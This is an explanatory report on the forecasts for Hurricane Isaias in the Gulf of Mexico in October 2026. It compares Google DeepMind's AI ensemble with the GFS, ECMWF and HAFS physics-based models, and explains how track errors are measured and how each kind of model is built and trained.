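# Hurricane Isaias, October 2026: track forecasts from Google DeepMind's model and from physics-based models

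## The storm, and how track forecasts are made and scored

Hurricane Isaias crossed the Gulf of Mexico in early October 2026 and came ashore near Destin, in the Florida Panhandle, on the night of 9 October. While it was still at sea, physics-based models at first predicted a slower, weaker storm heading toward southeastern Louisiana or Mississippi, while Google DeepMind's AI model predicted a faster, stronger one heading toward Alabama and the Panhandle. Physics-based models compute the future atmosphere by solving equations of motion, heat and moisture on a grid. DeepMind's model has instead learned from past weather how the atmosphere changes.

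The National Hurricane Center, the US government office that issues the official forecasts for Atlantic storms, had to choose between these forecasts before anyone knew where Isaias would go. Judging which forecast came closer, and by how much, requires the storm's actual path and an agreed way of measuring a forecast against it.

### The life of Isaias

Isaias started as a trough, an elongated zone of low pressure, in the southwestern Gulf. Forecasters tracked it as Invest 92L. An "invest" is a disturbance for which the Hurricane Center has begun to gather extra data and model forecasts. On Monday 5 October it was a patch of disorganised showers and thunderstorms, and the Center gave it a 30% chance of becoming a cyclone within 48 hours, according to Reuters' *30% chance of cyclone formation near southwestern Gulf of America, NHC says* (2026). A tropical depression, the weakest grade of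 tropical cyclone, looked likely to form midweek or later that week.

Isaias formed as a tropical depression on Tuesday, 6 October. The National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Depression Nine Advisory Number 1* (2026), issued at 4 p.m. Central time that day, put the centre about 630 miles southwest of the mouth of the Mississippi, with winds of 35 mph, and forecast that the depression would become a hurricane on Thursday. Twelve hours later, the winds had reached 40 mph and the depression had become Tropical Storm Isaias, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Isaias Advisory Number 3* (2026).

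Isaias became a hurricane late on Wednesday, slightly earlier than forecast. An Air Force Reserve aircraft had released dropsondes, instruments that measure wind and pressure as they fall, and their data showed winds of 75 mph, just over the 74 mph threshold for a hurricane. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Tropical Cyclone Update* (2026) reported the change at 10:30 that night, eighteen and a half hours after the storm was named. CBS News' *Hurricane Isaias strengthens to Category 2, threatens northern Gulf Coast* (2026) reported that Isaias reached Category 2, which covers winds of 96 to 110 mph, on Thursday. At 7:20 on Friday morning, the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Tropical Cyclone Update* (2026) raised the estimated wind speed to 120 mph, which made Isaias a Category 3 storm. Hurricanes of Category 3 and above are classed as major.

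As it neared the coast, Isaias weakened to just below major hurricane status, according to the Associated Press report in West Kentucky Star, *Isaias makes landfall near Destin as Category 2 hurricane*. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Tropical Cyclone Update* (2026) for the hour of landfall reported that radar showed the storm coming ashore near Destin at about 8:30 p.m. Central time (9:30 p.m. Eastern), with winds of 105 mph. By Saturday morning Isaias was post-tropical, meaning it had lost the structure of a tropical cyclone, according to WFTV's *Live updates* (2026).

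The table below lists the storm's positions from the five Hurricane Center bulletins. It includes Universal Time (UTC), five hours ahead of Central daylight time, because forecast models use it. The table corrects an error in the Friday morning bulletin, which gave the UTC time as 0820 instead of 1220.

| Stage | Central time | UTC | Centre | Winds | Pressure | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
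| Tropical depression | 6 Oct, 4:00 p.m. | 6 Oct, 21:00 | 22.1 N, 95.6 W | 35 mph | 1007 mb | E, 5 mph |
| Tropical storm | 7 Oct, 4:00 a.m. | 7 Oct, 09:00 | 22.0 N, 94.1 W | 40 mph | 1004 mb | ENE, 8 mph |
| Hurricane | 7 Oct, 10:30 p.m. | 8 Oct, 03:30 | 22.9 N, 91.9 W | 75 mph | 982 mb | ENE, 9 mph |
| Major hurricane | 9 Oct, 7:20 a.m. | 9 Oct, 12:20 | 27.0 N, 87.6 W | 120 mph | 959 mb | NNE, 15 mph |
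| Landfall | 9 Oct, 8:30 p.m. | 10 Oct, 01:30 | 30.4 N, 86.5 W | 105 mph | 971 mb | N, 19 mph |

Florida's governor had confirmed six deaths in the state by 13 October (Singh, 2026, *Six deaths confirmed in Florida from Hurricane Isaias, governor says*). That count excludes Alabama, where *Live updates* (Rawlins, Fortuna and colleagues, 2026) had also reported loss of life. Florida insurers had about 55,000 claims and an estimated $651 million in losses within two weeks (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Hurricane Isaias*). Early estimates of insured losses for the whole storm were higher. The analytics firm Verisk estimated $1–2 billion (Reuters, 2026, *Insured losses from Hurricane Isaias could reach $2 billion, Verisk says*), and Moody's estimated $2.5–4.5 billion (Evans, 2026, *Moody's estimates insured losses from hurricane Isaias in $2.5bn to $4.5bn range*).

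### Runs, lead times and ensembles

A model run is one forecast calculated from one starting time. It begins with an analysis, an estimate of the state of the atmosphere at that time, made using observations from satellites, aircraft, weather balloons and surface stations. The model then calculates how that state changes, step by step, to the end of the forecast period. For most models, a separate small program locates the storm's centre at each step, usually the point of lowest pressure or strongest low-level spin, and these positions form the track forecast. The big global models generally start at 00, 06, 12 and 18 UTC, and forecasters identify a run by its starting time, as in "the 12 UTC run of 7 October".

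Lead time is the time between the start of a forecast and the moment it describes. In the 12 UTC run of 7 October, the position for 12 UTC on 9 October has a lead time of 48 hours. Errors normally grow with lead time because small mistakes in the starting state compound. The public forecasts for Isaias show this effect. On Tuesday, three days before landfall, the Hurricane Center's first landfall range ran from New Orleans to Panama City Beach, roughly 250 miles of coast (Klos, 2026, *Tropical Depression 9 Forms in the Gulf*). On Friday morning, about fifteen hours before landfall, *Hurricane Isaias takes aim at Florida panhandle* (ABC News, 2026) gave a landfall within 40 miles of Pensacola, possibly between there and Destin, between 8 and 10 p.m. The storm made landfall about 40 miles east of Pensacola, within those hours.

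A forecast from Friday morning is of very little use in deciding which model to trust. Differences between forecasts made two or three days earlier matter here, but there are few of those to compare because Isaias made landfall only 76 and a half hours after the first advisory. Checking a 72-hour forecast against the storm's position at landfall requires a run from no later than 01:30 UTC on 7 October, four and a half hours after that advisory, and there are at most one or two such runs. Models also produced forecasts for the disturbance before it became a depression, but those runs had no well-defined centre to start from.

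A single run gives one track and no indication of how far to trust it. An ensemble is a set of forecasts, called members, for the same times, made with small differences, usually in the starting state and often in the model itself. The more the members spread out, the more the outcome depends on those small differences. On the day the depression formed, Klos wrote that the ensemble forecasts did not yet agree and attributed this to the shear and dry air ahead of the storm.

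Ensembles vary widely in size. The DeepMind system that Lowry (2026) discussed in *Isaias a Major Hurricane, Poised to Strike the Northern Gulf Coast* has 1,000 members. A larger ensemble helps most with unlikely outcomes. A landfall that happens in 1% of cases would appear in about ten of 1,000 members, but an ensemble of fifty would often miss it. A large ensemble does not correct an error that all its members share, such as turning the storm north too early.

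The ensemble mean is the average position of the storm over all members at a given time. It tends to have a smaller error than a typical member, because errors to the left and right partly cancel. But it can be a position that no member forecasts. Suppose that at some hour half the members have the storm at Grand Isle, Louisiana, and the other half have it at Destin, Florida. The mean is then about 29.8 N, 88.3 W, in open water some 50 km south of Alabama. A reader who sees only the mean would mistake two different forecasts for a confident forecast of an Alabama storm. The competing landfall forecasts for Isaias were on either side of Alabama, so it matters whether a quoted position comes from a mean, a single run or a cluster of members.

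### What carries a storm and what weakens it

The surrounding winds, which forecasters call the steering flow, largely determine where a hurricane goes. Its motion roughly matches the average wind through the layer of air it occupies. A weak, shallow storm follows the winds in the lowest few kilometres, while a strong one extends much higher and also responds to the winds there. Winds at different heights can blow in different directions, so a model that gets a storm's strength wrong can also get its track wrong, even if it forecasts the large-scale winds accurately.

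The positions in the table show that the steering flow changed. Isaias first drifted east at 5 mph, which suggests the flow was weak. It then turned left, toward the northeast and north, and sped up to nearly four times its original speed. Lowry wrote on Friday that a dip in the jet stream, the band of fast winds high in the atmosphere, was advancing. Such dips commonly carry Gulf storms northward in autumn.

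The turn is the hard part to forecast. When Isaias became a hurricane late on Wednesday, its centre was at 91.9 W, still west of Grand Isle. If it had turned due north then, it would have reached Louisiana, but it kept moving east for longer and reached Florida instead. Timing also affects the forecast position. An hour's delay meant a gap of 8 km between the forecast and actual positions while the storm was moving at 5 mph, and 31 km at its landfall speed. A storm that lags a little in the slow current may also meet the fast one later and in a different place, and the gap can then widen quickly.

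Wind shear is the change in wind speed or direction with height. It affects a hurricane's strength more than its track. A hurricane is strongest when it is upright, with warm air directly above the low-pressure centre. If the wind at 12 km is much stronger than the wind near the surface, it pushes the top of the storm downwind of the bottom. The thunderstorms then cluster on one side, dry air enters the core, the central pressure rises and the winds weaken.

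Forecasters expected this to happen to Isaias but were unsure when, which Lowry called the big wrinkle in the forecast. He expected strengthening upper-level winds to undercut the core at some point, but on Friday morning they had not yet done so, and the storm was crossing an eddy of unusually warm, deep water that gave it energy. After that, the storm's winds fell from 120 to 105 mph and its pressure rose by 12 millibars in thirteen hours. Shear produces this kind of late weakening, although the landfall bulletin gives no cause. Shear can also affect the track, because a storm reduced to its lower half follows the low-level winds.

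### Track error

Track error is the distance between the forecast and observed positions of the storm's centre at the same time. The forecast path can therefore be exactly right and the track error still large, if the storm moves along that path faster or slower than forecast.

For this reason it helps to split the error in two. Draw an arrow from the observed centre to the forecast centre, and break it into a piece along the direction in which the real storm was moving and a piece at right angles to that direction. The along-track part says whether the forecast was too fast (ahead of the storm) or too slow (behind it). The cross-track part says whether the forecast lay to the right or the left of the path. If the arrow reaches x kilometres east and y kilometres north, and the storm was heading toward compass bearing θ, then

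- along-track error = x sin θ + y cos θ, positive when the forecast is too fast;
- cross-track error = x cos θ − y sin θ, positive when the forecast is to the right.

The squares of the two parts add up to the square of the track error, as in any right-angled triangle.

An along-track error changes how many hours people on the coast have to prepare, while a cross-track error can change who needs to prepare. The worst conditions tend to lie near the centre and to the right of the path, which for a northbound storm on the Gulf Coast means east. During Isaias, a gauge at Panama City Beach, well east of landfall, recorded water 5.6 feet above the normal high-tide mark. A forecast that shifts the whole storm westward also moves the predicted surge from the Panhandle to the coast farther west.

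The observed position also has some error. The Center's bulletins round the position of the storm's centre to a tenth of a degree, about 11 km of latitude, and its specialists may revise the recorded positions when they review the data after the season. A difference of 10 or 15 km between two models is therefore too small to matter.

### Landfall error

Landfall error is reported separately for place and time. The place error is the distance between the forecast and observed landfall points. The time error is the number of hours by which the forecast landfall was early or late.

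A hypothetical forecast of landfall at Grand Isle, Louisiana (29.2 N, 90.0 W), would have missed the actual landfall near Destin (30.4 N, 86.5 W) by about 360 km (195 nautical miles). The latitudes differ by 1.2 degrees, or 133 km. The longitudes differ by 3.5 degrees, or 338 km, since meridians converge toward the poles and a degree of longitude here is only about 96.5 km. The straight-line distance is the square root of 133² + 338².

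If the imaginary storm reached Grand Isle at the same moment Isaias reached Destin, the place error would equal the track error and could be split into along-track and cross-track parts. Isaias was heading slightly east of north, at 10 degrees, so the formulas give a forecast about 190 km too slow and 310 km too far left. Isaias was moving at 31 km/h, so 190 km is about six hours of travel. The landfall time error is nevertheless zero. The Louisiana coast extends farther south than the Panhandle, so a slower storm has less water to cross and can reach Louisiana at the same time a faster one reaches Florida.

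If the imaginary storm also reached Grand Isle twelve hours after the real landfall, moving due north at 15 km/h, the place error would still be 360 km. But when Isaias came ashore, the imaginary storm would still have been 180 km south of Grand Isle, and the track error would have been about 460 km. All these figures describe the same forecast, so a quoted error means little unless the type of error and the hour are given with it.

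Landfall error can also be misleading when a storm runs nearly parallel to a coast, because a slight shift to one side can move the landfall by hundreds of kilometres or prevent it. Isaias met the Panhandle coast almost head-on, so the error in its forecast landfall location is a reasonable guide to how far left or right of the actual track a forecast was.

### Comparing like with like

Suppose two models forecast the same storm. Model A has errors of 100 km from an easy starting time and 300 km from a hard one, so its average is 200 km. Model B has an error of 120 km from the easy start and no forecast from the hard one, so its average is 120 km. Model B looks far better on average, but its error was 20 km larger than Model A's from the only starting time for which both made forecasts.

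Careful comparisons therefore use only start times for which every model in the table has a forecast, and compare the forecasts at the same lead times. Meteorologists call this a homogeneous sample. This matters more than usual for Isaias because there were so few runs. The early runs started from a weak, poorly organised storm far from the coast, and the late ones from a hurricane with aircraft flying through it. A model with no forecast from Tuesday night would score considerably better than if it had one. The drawback of a homogeneous sample is that each added model can shrink it further.

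The Hurricane Center bases its 21:00 UTC advisory on the state of the storm at 18:00 UTC. A large physics-based model that also starts at 18:00 UTC does not finish before the forecasters have to write the advisory, so the latest complete run they have is from 12:00 UTC. Scoring the official forecast against the 18:00 UTC run would be odd, because the forecasters could not have consulted it.

The Center's answer is to adjust the previous run. By 18 UTC the 12 UTC run is six hours old, and one can check where it had placed the storm for that hour. If it had the centre 40 km too far west, the adjustment slides the rest of its track 40 km east, so that it starts from the true position. The result then counts as an 18 UTC forecast:

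adjusted position = old forecast position + (observed centre now − old forecast of the centre now)

Forecasters call such a model "late" and its adjusted version "early". For example, the early version of the GFS, the US National Weather Service's global model, is labeled GFSI. The shift removes the error that has already appeared but doesn't change the model's forecast of the winds. A 48-hour forecast in the table is the old run's 54-hour position after the shift, or a still older run's 60-hour position if that is the only run available.

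This is the right test of what forecasters had to work with, but a less direct test of the model itself, because it mixes skill with speed of delivery. A model that finished in time could enter with its current run and avoid that penalty. A map of raw model tracks and one of the Center's comparison tables can therefore show different errors for the same model on the same day, and both can be correct.

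## The physics-based models: a slower, weaker storm farther west

The physics-based models forecast a fairly weak, slow-moving Isaias that would come ashore near Louisiana or coastal Mississippi, according to Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026). The two best-known are the Weather Service's GFS, whose ensemble is called GEFS, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) model, whose ensemble is called IFS ENS.

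### Estimating the starting state

A global model needs a value for wind, temperature, pressure and humidity in every cell of its grid, and there are far more cells than observations. Over the Gulf, aircraft sample a storm along a few lines, and buoys and ships report from scattered points. Satellites cover the rest, but they measure radiation rather than wind or temperature.

Modelling centres fill gaps in the observations with the model's own previous forecast, a procedure called data assimilation. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes the Centre's version, four-dimensional variational assimilation (4D-Var), which combines observations with a short-range forecast to produce the analysis from which the next run starts.

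For example, suppose the short forecast gives a pressure of 1000 mb at some point, with a typical error of 2 mb, and a buoy there reads 1004 mb, with a typical error of 1 mb. If the two errors are independent, the best estimate weights each value by the inverse square of its error. The buoy reading gets four times the weight of the forecast, and the estimate is 1003.2 mb.

4D-Var does this for the whole atmosphere over a window of several hours. It searches for the starting state x that makes the following penalty as small as possible:

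J(x) = (x − b)ᵀ B⁻¹ (x − b) + Σₜ (yₜ − Hₜ(x))ᵀ Rₜ⁻¹ (yₜ − Hₜ(x))

Here b is the short forecast, yₜ is the observations at time t, and Hₜ(x) is what the instruments would read at that time if the model had started from x. B and R contain the expected errors of the forecast and the observations. The penalty grows as x moves away from the short forecast and as the model run from x moves away from the observations. Including time lets the method correct things nobody measured. If a band of moist air moved north over three hours, only certain winds could have carried it, so the search adjusts the wind as well as the moisture.

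GFS uses a related method, hybrid 4DEnVar, according to Yang's *Soliciting Public Comments through May 15, 2026 on the Proposed Upgrade* (2026). This method uses an ensemble of short forecasts to estimate which errors occur together. If the members with a storm too far west also have the wrong wind over Florida, a wind observation from Florida will also shift the storm's position in the model.

### Calculating the forecast and finding the storm

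The model then applies equations for motion, heat, moisture and the conservation of mass. The one for the eastward wind u looks roughly like this:

du/dt = −(1/ρ) ∂p/∂x + f v + F

The first term on the right is the push from high pressure toward low, where ρ is the air's density and p is its pressure. The second is the deflection caused by the Earth's rotation, which depends on latitude (through f) and on the northward wind v. F covers friction and turbulence. The model uses these equations to calculate the state of every cell a few minutes ahead, then repeats the calculation from the new state. A three-day forecast takes hundreds of these steps.

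Halving the grid spacing takes roughly eight times as much computation, even with the same number of vertical levels, because there are four times as many columns of air and the time steps must be about half as long.

Much of the weather is still smaller than a cell. The rising air in a thunderstorm may be only a kilometre or two wide, yet the heat released as its water vapour condenses powers a hurricane. Global models therefore approximate thunderstorms with a convection scheme, which uses the temperature and humidity of a whole column to estimate how much air would rise, how much rain would fall and at what heights the heat would go. The scheme's formulas are based on physics, but they contain simplifications and adjustable numbers, and modellers keep revising them. ECMWF made fundamental changes to its convection scheme in Cycle 50r1, an upgrade that was less than five months old when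 it was used to forecast Isaias. ECMWF's *Blog from May, 2026* (2026) reports that showers forming over warm sea now spread farther inland in its forecasts.

A physics-based model outputs grids of wind, pressure and other variables, and a tracking program has to find the storm in them. The program typically starts near the storm's last known position and averages the points of lowest pressure and strongest spin at several heights. These points nearly coincide in a strong, upright storm but can be tens of kilometres apart in a weak or tilted one, so the first forecast positions for Isaias were less certain than a line on a map suggests.

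### The models in use in October 2026

The table gives the models' set-ups from the National Hurricane Center's *NHC Track and Intensity Models*, which the Center updated on 1 June 2026. HAFS is a regional hurricane model with two versions.

| Model | Grid spacing | Forecasts per run | Start times (UTC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFS | 13 km | 1 | 00, 06, 12, 18 |
| GEFS | 25 km | 31 | 00, 06, 12, 18 |
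| ECMWF model | 9 km | 1 | 00, 12 |
| IFS ENS | 9 km | 50 | 00, 12 |
| HAFS-A | 5.4 km, with 1.8 km around the storm | 1 | 00, 06, 12, 18, on request |
| HAFS-B | 6 km, with 2 km around the storm | 1 | 00, 06, 12, 18, on request |

*Medium-range Real-time AI NWP Convective Hazard Forecasts*, from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NSF NCAR), counts 51 members in the ECMWF ensemble because it includes the control, which starts from the unaltered analysis. ECMWF's *Description of the upgrade* explains that its single high-resolution forecast and the control had become identical, and that it now issues them as one forecast, called the control. The Center's table also omits some of the hours at which ECMWF runs its model, such as 06 UTC. ECMWF's *Confirmation* (2026) dates Cycle 50r1 from the 06 UTC run of 12 May.

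GFS's forecasts of Isaias very probably came from version 16. Yang's notice proposed replacing that version in October 2026 with version 17, which has a 9 km grid and a simulated ocean that responds to the weather above it. But Isaias came in the first nine days of that month, and the Weather Service tends to postpone upgrades when dangerous weather threatens, as Michaud (2025) explained for HAFS in *Upgrade to Hurricane Analysis and Forecast System (HAFS) to version 2.1*. GEFS was due to keep its older version for longer, because *Overview of Operational Modeling at NOAA's Environmental Modeling Center* (Tallapragada, 2025) scheduled its successor for early 2027.

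The models' run schedules matter for a storm this brief. Thirteen GFS runs started between the first advisory and landfall, compared with only seven ECMWF runs at the hours listed in the table. Each GFS run also takes about four hours to finish.

### Regional hurricane models

The Hurricane Analysis and Forecast System (HAFS) has been in operation since June 2023, according to *HAFS Enters Operations*, from HFIP, the US government's hurricane forecast improvement programme. HAFS puts a fine grid over the storm and moves the grid with it. About fifty cells of HAFS-A's inner grid would fit inside one GFS cell. At that spacing the model can calculate the larger thunderstorm updrafts directly, and the inner grid has no convection scheme.

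HAFS also starts from a more detailed representation of the storm. Before the forecast begins, a step called vortex initialisation adjusts the model's storm toward the observed one, and Michaud's notice lists changes to this step that represent the storm's strength more accurately. HAFS also assimilates data from the storm's inner core, including radar data from research aircraft. Early on 8 October, radar on one of those aircraft flying through Isaias showed a circulation that leaned northward with height, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026). A global grid would blur much of that detail. HAFS includes an ocean model too, so the simulated storm can stir up cooler water, which reduces its energy supply.

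Finer resolution doesn't make HAFS better than GFS at forecasting a storm's track. GFS supplies the weather at the edges of HAFS's regional domain, so errors in the GFS steering winds can enter there. Cangialosi's Hurricane Center presentation, *What the Models Do and What they Don't Do*, rates GFS and the ECMWF model as good for track but not for intensity, and HAFS as good for intensity but not as good for track. Even for intensity, the finer model isn't always better. PreventionWeb's *Which hurricane models should you trust in 2025?* (2025) reported that both versions of HAFS did less well in 2024 than the two older hurricane models they were meant to replace.

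### Why a coarse grid weakens a storm, and how that can move it

As a rule of thumb, a feature must span at least six grid cells for a model to represent it well. In a compact hurricane, the strongest winds may form a ring only 50 km across. That is two cells in GEFS, about four in GFS and between five and six in the ECMWF model.

A wider ring has much weaker winds. Air speeds up as it spirals inward, just as a spinning skater does when pulling in their arms. Without friction, air that started at rest 200 km from the centre, at 25 degrees north, would be circling at about 109 mph by the time it was 25 km from the centre. If the grid is too coarse for a ring with a radius under 50 km, the air reaches only about 52 mph. Friction slows real air, so these figures aren't forecasts, but they show how sensitive the peak wind is to the size of the core.

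Slower winds then evaporate less water from the sea, so less vapour condenses in the core and the pressure falls less, which keeps the winds weaker. The analysis can also start the storm too weak, because a dropsonde reading from the ring of strongest winds doesn't represent the average over a grid cell 13 or 25 km wide.

Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that GFS and the ECMWF model had the least skill of the main intensity models in the 2025 Atlantic season because they lack fine detail. Forecasters at the Hurricane Center typically don't use either model to forecast intensity, according to PreventionWeb.

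A storm's strength can affect its path because it affects how tall the storm is. The Hurricane Center has a set of very simple models that just move a storm with the winds from GFS or the ECMWF model, plus a small drift from the Earth's rotation. It runs them for three layers, all starting about 1.5 km above the sea. The shallow layer reaches up to about 3 km, the medium one to about 7 km and the deep one to about 12 km. If the three tracks diverge, the forecast depends on how tall the storm will be.

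If the eastward wind averages only 2 metres per second (4.5 mph) more in the deep layer than in the shallow one, a deep storm will be about 350 km east of a shallow one after 48 hours, roughly the east–west distance from Grand Isle to Destin.

The shift can go in either direction, depending on how the wind changes with height. The Center reported moderate westerly shear over Isaias on 8 October, meaning that the wind from the west increased with height. Under such shear, a model that makes a storm too weak would tend to put it too far west, which fits the Isaias forecasts. But an error in the steering winds can misplace a storm of any strength, so the fit alone doesn't establish the cause.

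### The case for trusting these models in early October

The argument for a physics-based model is that its equations hold for every storm, including one unlike any on record. An AI model learns only from past weather. The physics-based model has the advantage in principle, but this may have mattered less for Isaias, whose northward turn was common for an autumn storm in the Gulf. Physics-based models also rely on approximations, such as convection schemes, that modellers adjust to match past weather. Yang's notice for GFS version 17 includes a new treatment of wind shear and a revised link between thunderstorms and the air near the surface, both intended to improve hurricane intensity forecasts. These parts of the model mattered most for a sheared storm, and the agency evidently thought they could be improved.

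Forecasters can also explain a physics-based forecast by following the weather systems that steer the storm and checking them against observations. Cangialosi rates GFS and the ECMWF model as good for studying a storm's environment, and DeepMind's model as not good for it. In its discussion of 8 October, the Center explained that a ridge of high pressure was building westward from near the Bahamas and strengthening the south winds over the eastern Gulf, while a trough was sharpening over Texas, and that together they would turn Isaias northeast and then north. But this didn't establish exactly when the storm would turn, and it was compatible with landfall in several states. The Center also noted that the physics-based tracks still lay west of the AI ones, and its forecasters leaned toward DeepMind's ensemble mean and HCCA, a corrected blend of models.

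Physics-based models also have a long record. Cangialosi reports that the Hurricane Center's track errors are about 70% smaller than they were decades ago, and physics-based models were the main source of guidance for most of that time. The best-performing model often changed from one season to the next between 2001 and 2025, so the record supports the approach more than any one model. The record also suggests how unusual the disagreement over Isaias was. Track forecasts are typically off by 30 to 40 miles per day of lead time, or 90 to 120 miles at three days. Grand Isle and Destin are about 225 miles apart, so unless Isaias hit Alabama, between them, at least one forecast was going to be much worse than usual.

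The ECMWF model's reputation gave less reason to trust its track than it had a few years earlier. Local 10 still calls it the world's leading physics-based global model, but reports that DeepMind's model and ECMWF's own AI model had smaller track errors than it did in 2025. By 8 October 2026, the Center was describing DeepMind's ensemble mean and HCCA as its best track guidance of the year.

A better argument is that physics-based forecasts contain information that AI forecasts lack. The US weather agency NOAA combined GEFS with an AI counterpart into a 62-member ensemble, which consistently beat both the AI-only and the physics-only ensemble in initial tests, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). If GEFS added no information, including it should have made the AI ensemble worse. This is a good reason to keep physics-based members in a blend, but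 not to prefer them when the two groups predict that a storm will hit different states.

AI models also depend on physics-based ones for their starting point. DeepMind's model begins from ECMWF's estimate of the current atmosphere, as Local 10 explains. ECMWF is testing an AI system that forecasts directly from observations, but it is still a prototype. This dependence is good evidence for the quality of ECMWF's starting estimate, but much weaker evidence for the quality of the forecast that ECMWF's equations produce from it. DeepMind's model started from much the same picture of the Gulf and forecast a different track for Isaias, so most of the disagreement between the two models probably came from how each projected the weather forward.

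## The DeepMind model: a faster, stronger storm farther east

Google DeepMind's model forecast a stronger, faster-moving Isaias that would come ashore in coastal Alabama or the Florida Panhandle, as Lowry reported.

The model uses a neural network to predict the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations containing millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training changes the parameters until the network's output is close to known answers. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, *Nature*, 6 August 2026) presented the model, WeatherNext Cyclones. The model's method, the functional generative network, comes from an earlier DeepMind paper, *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025).

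### One step of six hours

The network takes in two states of the global atmosphere, the current one and the one six hours earlier, and produces the state six hours ahead. The two input states together show how the weather is changing. Each state is a grid of just over a million points, spaced a quarter of a degree apart (about 28 km). At each point, the forecast gives temperature, humidity, the height of the pressure surface and the three components of the wind at 13 levels, plus six surface quantities such as sea-level pressure and sea surface temperature. That is 84 numbers per point and about 87 million for the whole state.

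The network also receives a map of land and mountains, the time of day and the time of year. It doesn't receive satellite images, dropsonde readings or the temperature of the sea below the surface. Its inputs therefore didn't directly measure how deep the warm water went in the eddy that Isaias crossed.

In each step, the network first passes the information from the million grid points to a mesh of about 41,000 points spread evenly over the globe. In each of the next 24 layers, every mesh point combines its own information with that of the points linked to it. A final stage converts the result back to the grid. The network then uses this forecast as the starting point for the next step. A three-day forecast takes 12 steps and a 15-day forecast takes 60. The network does not solve equations for pressure forces or the effect of the Earth's rotation. Any agreement between the forecast winds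 and those physical relations comes from the weather data used in training.

Besides forecasting the weather, the network produces maps for cyclones. One map gives the probability that a cyclone's centre lies at each point, and others give the peak wind, central pressure and size that a storm there would have. To train the network to produce the first map, the developers turned each recorded storm position into a smooth bump on the grid, according to a referee's summary in the journal's *Peer Review File* (2026). A tracking program starts at the storm's observed position, follows the bump from step to step and reads the other values off the other maps.

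The storm maps are outputs only, so the network's forecast of the peak wind isn't an input to the next step. One referee thought this one-way design undercut the paper's claim of a paradigm shift. In a physics-based model, a storm that is too weak can take the wrong track. In DeepMind's model, a storm can influence its own path only as it appears in the gridded weather. The higher peak wind forecast for Isaias therefore didn't cause the more easterly track, although both came from the same network.

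### How random numbers become different forecasts

Run as described so far, the network would give the same answer every time. To make an ensemble, each member draws 32 random numbers at every six-hour step. These numbers enter at layers throughout the network that rescale the signals passing through it, which has much the same effect as changing the parameters slightly:

θ = θ* + Δ · ε

Here θ* is the trained set of parameters, ε is the 32 random numbers, and Δ is a table of how far each random number shifts each parameter. Training determines both θ* and Δ, so the model learns how much and in what ways its members should differ.

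All members of the DeepMind ensemble start from the same analysis of the weather, while IFS ENS members start from slightly altered analyses. On 6 October there was some doubt about exactly where the weak, poorly organised depression was centred. The DeepMind ensemble could reflect that doubt only through differences in the network.

DeepMind also trains four separate networks, each from different initial parameters, and takes nearly equal numbers of ensemble members from each. Where the four disagree, the training data did not determine the answer. The random numbers instead represent details of the weather that the inputs are too coarse to show.

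Each draw of 32 numbers applies to the whole globe. If every grid point had its own random draw, the local forecasts within a member would be unrelated. Because so few numbers control 87 million outputs, a draw that strengthens the ridge near the Bahamas tends to strengthen the south wind beside it too. A physics-based model gets this kind of consistency from its equations.

### What the training rewards

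Training lowers a quantity called the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For one variable at one place it is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

F(z) is the forecast probability that the value will be z or less, and y is the value that occurred. The term 1[z ≥ y] is 0 when z is below y and 1 otherwise, as F would be if the forecast had been certain and correct. The score adds up the squared difference between F and this term over all values of z, so a lower score is better.

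For an ensemble of N members, x₁ to x_N, DeepMind uses a version that doesn't depend on the size of the ensemble:

fair CRPS = (1/N) Σₙ |xₙ − y| − (1 / 2N(N−1)) Σₙ Σₘ |xₙ − xₘ|

The first term is the members' average error. The second rewards differences between members, so an ensemble whose members cluster around a wrong value scores worse than one with the same average error and more spread. The same formula becomes the energy score for storm positions when points on a map replace single values and distances replace differences.

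In training, N is only 2, so the formula simplifies: the score is zero if the true value lies between the two draws, and otherwise it is the distance from the true value to the nearer draw. If the wind turned out to be 24 metres per second, draws of 20 and 30 would score 0, and draws of 27 and 30 would score 3.

Over many cases, the network gets the lowest average score when its probabilities match how often events happen. Spreading the draws as widely as possible would not achieve this, because the draws are independent and nothing ensures that they land on opposite sides of the truth. If the range is too wide, both draws will often land far out on the same side, and if it is too narrow, both will often miss together.

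The score treats each place and variable separately, so it doesn't measure whether the ridge and the wind next to it are consistent with each other. A referee for the *Nature* paper raised this as a central concern, since an ensemble could be well calibrated at every point and still contain impossible weather maps. One test that addresses this concern averages the forecasts over areas from 120 to 3,828 km across, where errors in the overall pattern would show up. Alet and colleagues found that the new model beat DeepMind's earlier model, GenCast, on these averages for every variable, level, area size and lead time, even though GenCast trains on whole maps and so should have the advantage. In the method paper, they speculate that the 32 shared random numbers are responsible.

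The method paper also lists some defects. Some fields, mainly humidity high in the atmosphere, show faint honeycomb patterns that follow the mesh. One of the trained networks produced unstable forecasts, so the developers discarded it and trained another.

### Past weather and past storms

The training uses three sets of data.

| Data | Contents | Origin | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | Global weather every six hours, 1979 to January 2018 | ECMWF's 2016 model and 4D-Var, applied to past observations | The first and longest part of training |
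| HRES-fc0 | Starting states of ECMWF's operational forecasts since 2016 | The ECMWF model in use at the time, with observations from within three hours | Later training, and the start of each live forecast |
| IBTrACS | Positions, winds, pressures and sizes of nearly 5,000 storms | Weather agencies' records | Training the storm maps |

Training starts with a coarse, one-degree version of ERA5 and twelve-hour steps, then moves to the finer grid and six-hour steps. For a while, the developers train only the storm outputs and keep the rest of the network fixed, before training everything together. In the last stage, the network makes up to eight steps in a row and is scored on the errors at every step, which trains it to handle errors from its own earlier steps. Eight steps cover only two days, so a five-day forecast, which takes 20 steps, is much longer than any forecast the network makes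 in training.

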